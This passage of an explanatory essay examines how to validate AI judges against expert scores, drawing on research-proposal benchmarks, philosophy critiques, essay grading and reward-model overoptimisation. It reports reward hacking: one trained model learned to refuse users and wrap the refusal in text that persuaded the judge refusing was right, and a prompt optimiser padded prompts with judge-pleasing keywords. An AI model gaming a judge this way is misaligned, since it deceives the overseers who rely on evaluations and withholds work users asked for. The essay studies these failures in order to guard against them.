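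| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All ratings | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose by nine points among confident researchers, but the margin of error on that rise is about 17 points because there were only 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after. One researcher made 30 of the 58 later comparisons. Their agreement with the other pair was 62%, barely above the 59% for all of their ratings before discussion.

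Some of the rise may also come from people dropping preferences they could no longer defend. In one recorded discussion, a researcher was strongly confident that the best of three proposals was a simple study of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces. The partner thought the idea lacked novelty and mentioned related research that the first researcher hadn't seen. They agreed to disagree, but the first researcher gave the two leading proposals the same final score. A tie doesn't count as a preference, so the disagreement disappeared from the data even though neither person had changed their mind about which proposal was best.

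Two other results are more favourable to discussion. When Baig and colleagues averaged the strongly confident ratings from before the discussion with the partner's scores, agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than without averaging. The conversation may therefore have added something that combining two scores did not. The effect of discussion also looks larger when the researcher saw a big difference in quality. Among confident preferences between proposals for different questions, with a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 79% after.

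### The 92 pairs

The final benchmark keeps only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion and with a gap of at least two points. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The reference label for each pair is one researcher's preference, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

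Baig and colleagues wanted to estimate how well another researcher would do, but in most of the 92 pairs the two proposals answer different questions, and often nobody in the opposing pairs had scored both. They therefore drew one score for each proposal, possibly from different people, and counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. This matched the reference label 77% of the time, over the 85 pairs that didn't end in a tie.

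Comparing scores from two people adds noise, because one may be a harsher marker than the other, so the 77% may be a little too low. The more usual method counts only the pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals. According to Baig and colleagues, that gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

But the agreement rate also depends on which pairs the cap removed. Removing surplus pairs at random would have given a rate anywhere from 70% to 82%. When Baig and colleagues removed every pair containing one of the four most common proposals, human agreement fell to about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs.

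The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the reference label on 60% of the 92 pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If 19 people tossed a coin for each pair, their scores would vary by about the same amount, and the highest would typically be about 60%.

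Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, which is the better evidence that it wasn't guessing. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answer different questions. On the 18 pairs that answer the same question, it scored only 31% when it could see the question. Its explanations suggest that it often favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, which the rubric told raters to disregard. On the 52 pairs without the most common proposals, it scored 62%, and its gap to the researchers was about 8 points instead of 17.

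Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest at 41%. A judge that guesses at random would score that low on 92 pairs about 6% of the time, so one such score among 19 models is not evidence that a model tends to prefer bad proposals.

Readers of the TASTE announcement doubted that the researchers were given enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, then 60 minutes to discuss them with a partner. That is six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. A proposal is about 250 words, so six minutes is enough to read it several times, but it leaves little time to look up earlier work or think through how an experiment might fail. The researchers also sometimes rated proposals outside their specialism.

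Readers also pointed out that the researchers could discuss their opinions and the models couldn't. The results fit the narrower conclusion that models did worse than researchers who had talked to a partner. Before discussion, when confident researchers saw a two-point gap between proposals for different questions, they agreed with the other pair of researchers 59% of the time, about the same as Fable 5's score on the benchmark. The two figures cover different pairs of proposals, so they neither show nor rule out that Fable 5 is as good as a researcher working alone.

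### More right, or only more alike

Agreement can rise without the reference score getting any better. Suppose four experts score a critique, each with an independent error whose variance is 0.02. The error variance of their average is 0.005. If the other three adopt the most persuasive expert's score, all four agree perfectly, but the error variance of the average rises to 0.02. If they all settle on the original average instead, they also agree perfectly, and the error variance stays at 0.005. The average becomes more accurate only if the discussion uncovers a mistake.

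The scores after discussion look the same in the first two cases. Estimating the noise from these scores would give zero, suggesting that a perfect judge could match the experts exactly. The estimate should therefore use the scores from before discussion, which LMCA preserves.

Experiments on questions with known answers have had mixed results. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had students estimate facts and then showed them other students' estimates. The answers became more alike and the students more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Joaquín Navajas and colleagues (2018) had groups of five discuss questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and agree on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of people's separate guesses.

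The students in the first experiment saw only numbers, while the groups in the second could give reasons. This difference supports the rule in the LMCA meetings that raters should change a score only for a reason. But someone who remembers the height of a building can correct the others, while no one can supply the right score for the critique about forced relocation by recalling a fact.

The recordings of the TASTE discussions give a rough idea of how many disagreements came from a mistake. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

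| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

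In about a quarter of the disagreements, one person had misread the proposal or didn't know the earlier work. Pointing this out should make their score more accurate. Another 44% came from different expectations or priorities. Discussion can lead two researchers to agree in these cases, but usually neither can show that the other is wrong without running the experiment.

Discussion probably helps experts judge more accurately what a text says and whether it is new, but there is much less evidence that it helps them judge how valuable the work is. Conformity between partners cannot fully explain the higher agreement between separate pairs in TASTE, but both pairs came from the same small research community and may share its assumptions.

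A test based on results could go beyond comparing scores with those of experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and measures how much computing power its experiments need to reach an expert's result. The baseline is the best attempt by a human expert on each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

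This doesn't show that the TASTE researchers' preferences were wrong. Designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing which problem to work on, and Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5 on TASTE. But Sherburn can find that a model is better than the experts, while a model would lose marks on TASTE for choosing better proposals than the researchers did.

### Dropping disputed items

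TASTE reached 77% agreement mostly by excluding weaker preferences. After discussion, the researchers had 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. They held 65 of these with strong confidence, and only 19 of the 65 also had a two-point gap. The benchmark therefore covers about one in twenty of the researchers' preferences.

This is a reasonable way to build a test when the alternative is to use labels that other experts contradict half the time. But a developer who wants help choosing between research proposals will mostly face the kind of close choices that TASTE leaves out. Raters using the rubric were told to expect many proposals to be about equally good. Getting all 92 pairs right would show that a judge can spot large differences in quality, but not whether it can spot smaller ones.

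Filtering can also change the apparent gap between people and models when neither has changed. The researchers in the opposing pairs mostly agreed with the reference label on 63 of the 92 pairs and mostly disagreed on 16. The other 13 were evenly split or had no usable comparison. Fable 5's accuracy was 64% on the 63 agreed pairs and 56% on the 16 contested ones. If Baig and colleagues had kept only the 63, human agreement would have risen far above 77%, because they would have selected the pairs for high agreement. Fable 5's score would have risen by only four points, so it would have seemed much further behind.

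Agreement is also a risky measure of data quality. Baig and colleagues collected ratings for another 24 questions from four of the ten researchers, using a slightly different method. They considered these ratings lower quality because agreement was much lower. They may be right, but low agreement could also mean that the questions were harder.

In philosophy, dropping disputed items would change what the test measures. Two of the three lasting disputes in the LMCA rating test were about how compelling an example is and how much weight an appeal to freedom deserves. The critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, whose mistake is logical, would easily pass such a filter. A dataset of only such items would have excellent agreement but would mainly test whether a judge can find logical errors.

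### Rewriting the rubric until experts agree

Developers can keep the disputed items and change the instructions, as Chrome for Developers recommends when kappa is too low. This sometimes fixes a real ambiguity, but a new rule can also produce agreement by settling the disputed question in advance.

Suppose Cooper and colleagues added a rule that an objection earns almost no credit if the position's author must have known about it. All four raters might then score the critique about forced relocation near 0.13. If the rule instead gave full credit for raising any important value the position fails to mention, they might all score it near 0.70. Either rule would produce near-perfect agreement, so we couldn't tell from the agreement which score is better. An AI judge that gave 0.70 would match the raters almost exactly under the second rule but differ from them by about 0.57 under the first.

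Cooper and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these choices by adding context to the position. If the proposal for mixed districts explained why equal access to schools and transport outweighs the freedom to choose a neighbourhood, the bare objection would clearly be weak, and a good critique would have to answer that explanation. The raters could then agree because they had more information, without a rule that fixed the score. They would be rating a slightly different argument, though, and the original short one would still have no agreed score.

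Context helps less when experts expect different experimental results. Baig and colleagues recommend that researchers then rate only proposals in their own narrower areas. Specialists should misread less and know more of the earlier work. But they may also agree more because they learned the same assumptions, so it would help to have a few outsiders rate the same proposals and to keep their scores separate.

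## Does closeness to experts hold on new texts and under optimisation?

Even good expert scores cover only the texts in the validation set. The judge will later score other texts, including some from people or models optimising for a high score.

### Averages that hide weak spots

Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 95% of answers to questions it can answer itself, and on 60% of answers to questions it can't. On a validation set where it can answer 90% of the questions, its overall agreement is 91.5%. If a developer then uses the same judge on a set where it can answer only half the questions, its agreement drops to 77.5%.

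Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found a gap of this kind. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all of them, and three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then marked the answers too. These are the kappas for two of the judges:

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
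|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly. On the rest, its marking was little better than chance, which a single kappa for the whole set would not show.

Giving the judges a correct reference answer largely solved the problem, even when a person hadn't written it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with a human-written reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that came with their 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer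 by invalid reasoning.

These judges are old, and current models could answer many more of the questions. The weakness probably now appears on harder questions, which are the ones developers most need help with. In philosophy there is often no correct answer to give the judge. The nearest substitute might be an expert's notes on the position, such as a reminder that Aunt Dahlia's first premise only reports a belief. Writing separate notes for each critique would take about as long as grading it, but one set could serve every critique of the same position.

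A judge's closeness to experts on one kind of work is also a poor guide to its closeness on another. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, compares five ways of instructing a judge on four benchmarks with expert scores. The simplest puts the experts' rubric into a single prompt. Another first has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail. Two split the grading into parts, one with weighted sub-criteria and the other with a checklist. The last uses an algorithm to revise the prompt until the judge's scores fit a set of model-written examples. The table shows GPT-4.1's mean absolute error as a share of the scale.

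| Method | School essays | Biology answers | AI agents ordering DNA | Replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| Grading in parts | 0.136 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.235 |
| Optimised prompt | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The rewritten rubric has a tiny lead on school essays, so a developer who tested only on those might choose it. But on replies to harmful requests, the rewritten rubric's error is more than four times that of the single rubric. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default.

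They suspect that the optimised prompts overfitted to the model-written examples. In some cases, a prompt may simply have led the models to give every item the same score. That would explain why four of the five models had exactly the same error, 0.188, with the optimised prompt on the DNA task.

### New models and small validation sets

The models that a judge grades also change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to the same question. The labels came from answer keys, so they contained no expert noise. They trained the judges on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard maths problems, and then tested them on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

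Every judge did worse on the newer models' answers to the maths problems. A stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, which would explain some of the drop. But retraining on newer answers improved every judge, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so some of the drop came from unfamiliarity. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training.

Small validation sets make this worse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a judge of computer code reached 80% agreement on the 15 items used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If it still matched the same 12 of the first 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that those 39 were labelled by a model calibrated on human labels, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Even without tuning, 12 matches out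 of 15 would be compatible with a true agreement rate from 52% to 96%.

### Training a judge on LMCA ratings

A judge can also get close to expert scores by relying on features that only correlate with them. In LMCA, model-written critiques tend to be weak, so one such feature is prose that reads like a model's.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes the most direct test so far. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on LMCA's expert ratings. AI judges usually reason in writing before they give a score, but the experts had left few comments, so there was little human reasoning to train on. The researchers therefore asked for a single digit from 0 to 9 with no reasoning, and read off the probability $p_k$ that the model assigned to each digit $k$. The judge's score is the average digit:

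$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p_k$$

This single-digit method gives the same score every time and takes much less compute than sampling several long answers. It also loses little accuracy for Qwen, whose weighted pairwise ranking error before training was 0.108 with a single digit and 0.100 with written reasoning.

Training pulls these probabilities towards the bell curve mentioned earlier. If $\mu$ is the rating on the digit scale and $w$ is the width of the curve, the target probabilities and the loss are

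$$q_k = \frac{e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2w^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{-(j-\mu)^2/2w^2}} \qquad\qquad L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k$$

With a rating of 3 and a width of 1, for example, the target puts 40% on the digit 3, 24% each on 2 and 4, and 5% each on 1 and 5. A near miss therefore incurs only a small penalty, which makes sense when the expert's rating is uncertain.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split for three passes. All five judges beat the untrained model on critiques they hadn't seen. They closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one split, three passes reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.076, and twelve reduced it to 0.053, even with fewer training critiques.

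The judge improved on all five splits of the data, so the gain is unlikely to be due to a lucky split. But the splits reuse the same critiques and essentially one expert's ratings, so the judge may partly have learned Cooper's personal rating habits.

Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. On one test set, the results for critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower were:

| Written by | Number | Untrained judge's mean score | Untrained judge gave 0.9 or more | Trained judge gave 0.9 or more |
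|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge may have favoured models' fluent, confident style. Cooper and colleagues also included some model-written critiques in LMCA because other AI judges had overrated them, which could also explain the gap between 29% and 10%. The gap rests on only about 17 critiques by models and 4 by people. The trained judge may have improved by learning to recognise bad arguments, or by learning to give models' prose lower scores, which would lead it to underrate a good critique by a model.

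The researchers tested the judges on reworded critiques and on Mandarin translations. The trained judges kept their advantage on the reworded critiques, and their scores hardly changed. In Mandarin, they did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits. Stopping training too early may partly explain this, because the twelve-pass judge cut the Mandarin error on its split from 0.098 to 0.055.

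These results show that the judge hadn't simply memorised the wording of its training examples. It could still be relying on cues that survive rewording, such as the length of a critique or the stock objections that models often raise. Stable scores under rewording are also poor evidence of good judgment, because the untrained judge's scores barely changed either, and it gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the weak model-written critiques.

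The reverse test would be more informative, because it keeps a critique's wording and changes whether the critique is right. The strong critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument objects that the premise "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" contains a hidden moral claim. If a researcher changes the premise to "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs about the weather are true", the critique reads just as well but is now wrong. A judge that follows the argument should lower its score sharply. Testing how well the judge ranks model-written critiques against one another would also show whether it relies on distinguishing models' writing from people's.

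### Length and style in student essays

Length, the simplest surface cue, can predict human scores on school essays better than a language model does. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, compared with only 0.42 for the typical model's scores.

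| Method | Weighted kappa with human scores |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 0.604 |
| Average of the best three models, calibrated | 0.621 |
| Word count alone, calibrated | 0.688 |
| One human with another | 0.745 |
| Best three models plus word count, calibrated | 0.758 |

"Calibrated" means that Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to decide which values count as a 1, a 2 and so on. A developer who went by distance alone would choose the word counter over all of these models, although it would give an essay and a shopping list of the same length the same score. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 without calibration, but on only 50 essays, so its true figure could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

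*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT and Llama models. The models gave higher scores than people did to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower scores to longer essays with small language errors.

At university level, the bias seems to be the opposite. A University of Cambridge (2026) study of more than 750 psychology essays found that AI systems gave higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences, and the human examiners did not. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to ThePrint.

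The findings are compatible because each study measures a judge's bias relative to its own human graders. University essays usually have a word limit, so examiners have less reason to reward length. A judge that gives length moderate weight could therefore seem to underweight it compared with school graders and overweight it compared with university examiners. Adding a bonus for length, as the best method in the table does, would probably worsen the judge's marking of university essays.

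Human graders follow surface cues too. No More Marking, a British company that sells AI-assisted grading, has judges choose the better of two pieces of school writing. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, report that the company's AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time, and that people agree with each other about 85% of the time. According to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, all the big disagreements between the AI and people up to that point were human errors, mostly caused by handwriting. That conclusion is plausible, though the company has an obvious interest in it.

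Christodoulou also tried to think of a way to get an undeserved top mark from the AI judges and couldn't. That is mildly reassuring, but an algorithm that can submit thousands of texts and see their scores can search far more thoroughly than a person.

### Two judges with the same correlation

Suppose two judges both have a correlation of 0.85 with true quality. The first makes random errors. The second has no random errors but favours long texts. If $q$ is quality, $\varepsilon$ is random error and $L$ is length, each with a standard deviation of 1 and unrelated to the others, their scores are

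$$J_1 = 0.85\,q + 0.53\,\varepsilon \qquad\qquad J_2 = 0.85\,q + 0.53\,L$$

When a developer uses either judge to pick the best of 100 ordinary texts, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen text is then 0.85 × 2.5, or about 2.1, standard deviations better than average, so the two judges are equally useful here.

Now suppose writers learn that they can vary length freely without affecting quality, so that lengths spread out more.

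| Standard deviation of length | Gain from best of 100, random-error judge | Gain from best of 100, length judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The length judge is now mostly picking long texts. If padding slightly lowers quality, optimisation can make the texts worse than they were at the start. For example, if each standard deviation of extra length lowers quality by 0.1 standard deviations but raises the judge's score by 0.44, a writer who cares only about the score will keep padding. After 20 standard deviations of padding, the text has lost 2 standard deviations of quality, nearly everything the developer gained by picking the best of 100.

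Both judges are the same distance from the experts on ordinary texts, so the developer can't detect a problem from that distance. A regression like UK AISI's could reveal one if the developer thought to include length as a variable.

### From nonsense essays to reward models

People have fooled essay-scoring programs in a similar way. In 2001, Donald Powers and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service invited experts to trick its program e-rater. One expert got a very high score by writing a few paragraphs and repeating them 37 times. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, built BABEL with students. The program turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense, and commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks.

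Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect systematically in 2022. They studied reward models, which are judges that developers use to train other models. One large reward model played the part of the human experts and labelled the data for training smaller ones. The researchers then optimised texts for the smaller models' scores and watched what happened to the large model's score. When they picked the best of $n$ texts, it roughly followed

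$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the texts from where they started, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller model. The large model's score rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Picking from more texts is a fairly gentle form of optimisation, since going from the best of 100 to the best of 10,000 only raises $d$ from 1.9 to 2.9, but training can raise it much further.

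Judges that follow a written rubric have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. It then fell while the cheaper judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. This can't be explained by the cheaper judge being too generous by a constant amount, because the two scores would then still rise and fall together.

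### Similar agreement, different results

A judge's distance to expert scores doesn't reliably show how well it will hold up when other models are trained on its scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of the experts. They trained smaller judges to match its scores, then trained other models to get high scores from those judges. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa) multiplied by 100.

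| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Pleased the judge but not gpt-oss-120b |
| 4B, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Pleased both |
| 4B, developed its own reasoning | 85.1 | Pleased the judge but not gpt-oss-120b |

A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the first, which was a worse training target than the second.

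The second judge's success was misleading. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one model trained on that judge and found that it had learned to refuse the user's request and surround the refusal with text persuading the judge that refusing was right. This fooled gpt-oss-120b, even after they rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. It also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the trained model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

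Optimisation can exploit a judge even when no model is trained. Wahi describes a system that automatically revised a prompt to raise its score. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the revised prompt added boilerplate full of those keywords before every explanation.

Nobody has yet reported training a model against the LMCA judge. Its developers see that as the natural next step and expect a major challenge from reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing better work.

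### Fresh labels, second judges and adversarial items

People who favour expert scores can blame these failures on old scores, and collecting new ones on the texts that optimisation produces would sometimes help. It would have worked well against the model that learned to refuse, since anyone who read a few of its answers would have noticed. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback only slows overoptimisation, and that each round helps less than the one before.

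New expert ratings also take time. At 5 to 15 minutes for a short critique, 100 ratings take an expert between 8 and 25 hours. A developer can save time by sending experts the texts that the judge scores highest, because overrated texts are concentrated there. In the last row of the length example, the developer expects the chosen texts to be 2.1 standard deviations above average, but they are only 0.4 above. Ten expert scores would be enough to detect this difference.

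A second judge that plays no part in training is much cheaper. A developer could have used the scores from Yang and colleagues' stronger judge to decide to stop training at step 240. But the second judge must not share the first one's weaknesses. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have been less affected by the trick. A developer who repeatedly picks the version that the second judge scores highest is also gradually optimising against that judge.

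Developers can also make the target harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick worked every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell by 16 to 18 points, compared with more than 21 without the change. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair faults in a rubric before training.

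Adversarial test items are texts designed to get a higher score than they deserve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends adversarial prompts alongside new human judgments. The Educational Testing Service similarly developed a check for BABEL essays. Such items catch only the tricks that people already know about. Liu and colleagues included rules against earlier tricks in their judge's instructions from the start, but training still produced a new one.

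The best source of new validation items is probably optimisation against the judge. Before relying on the judge, a developer can train a model against it, have experts score the texts it rates highest, and add the overrated ones to the validation set. For the LMCA judge, Cooper and other experts would rate critiques written specifically to get high scores from it.
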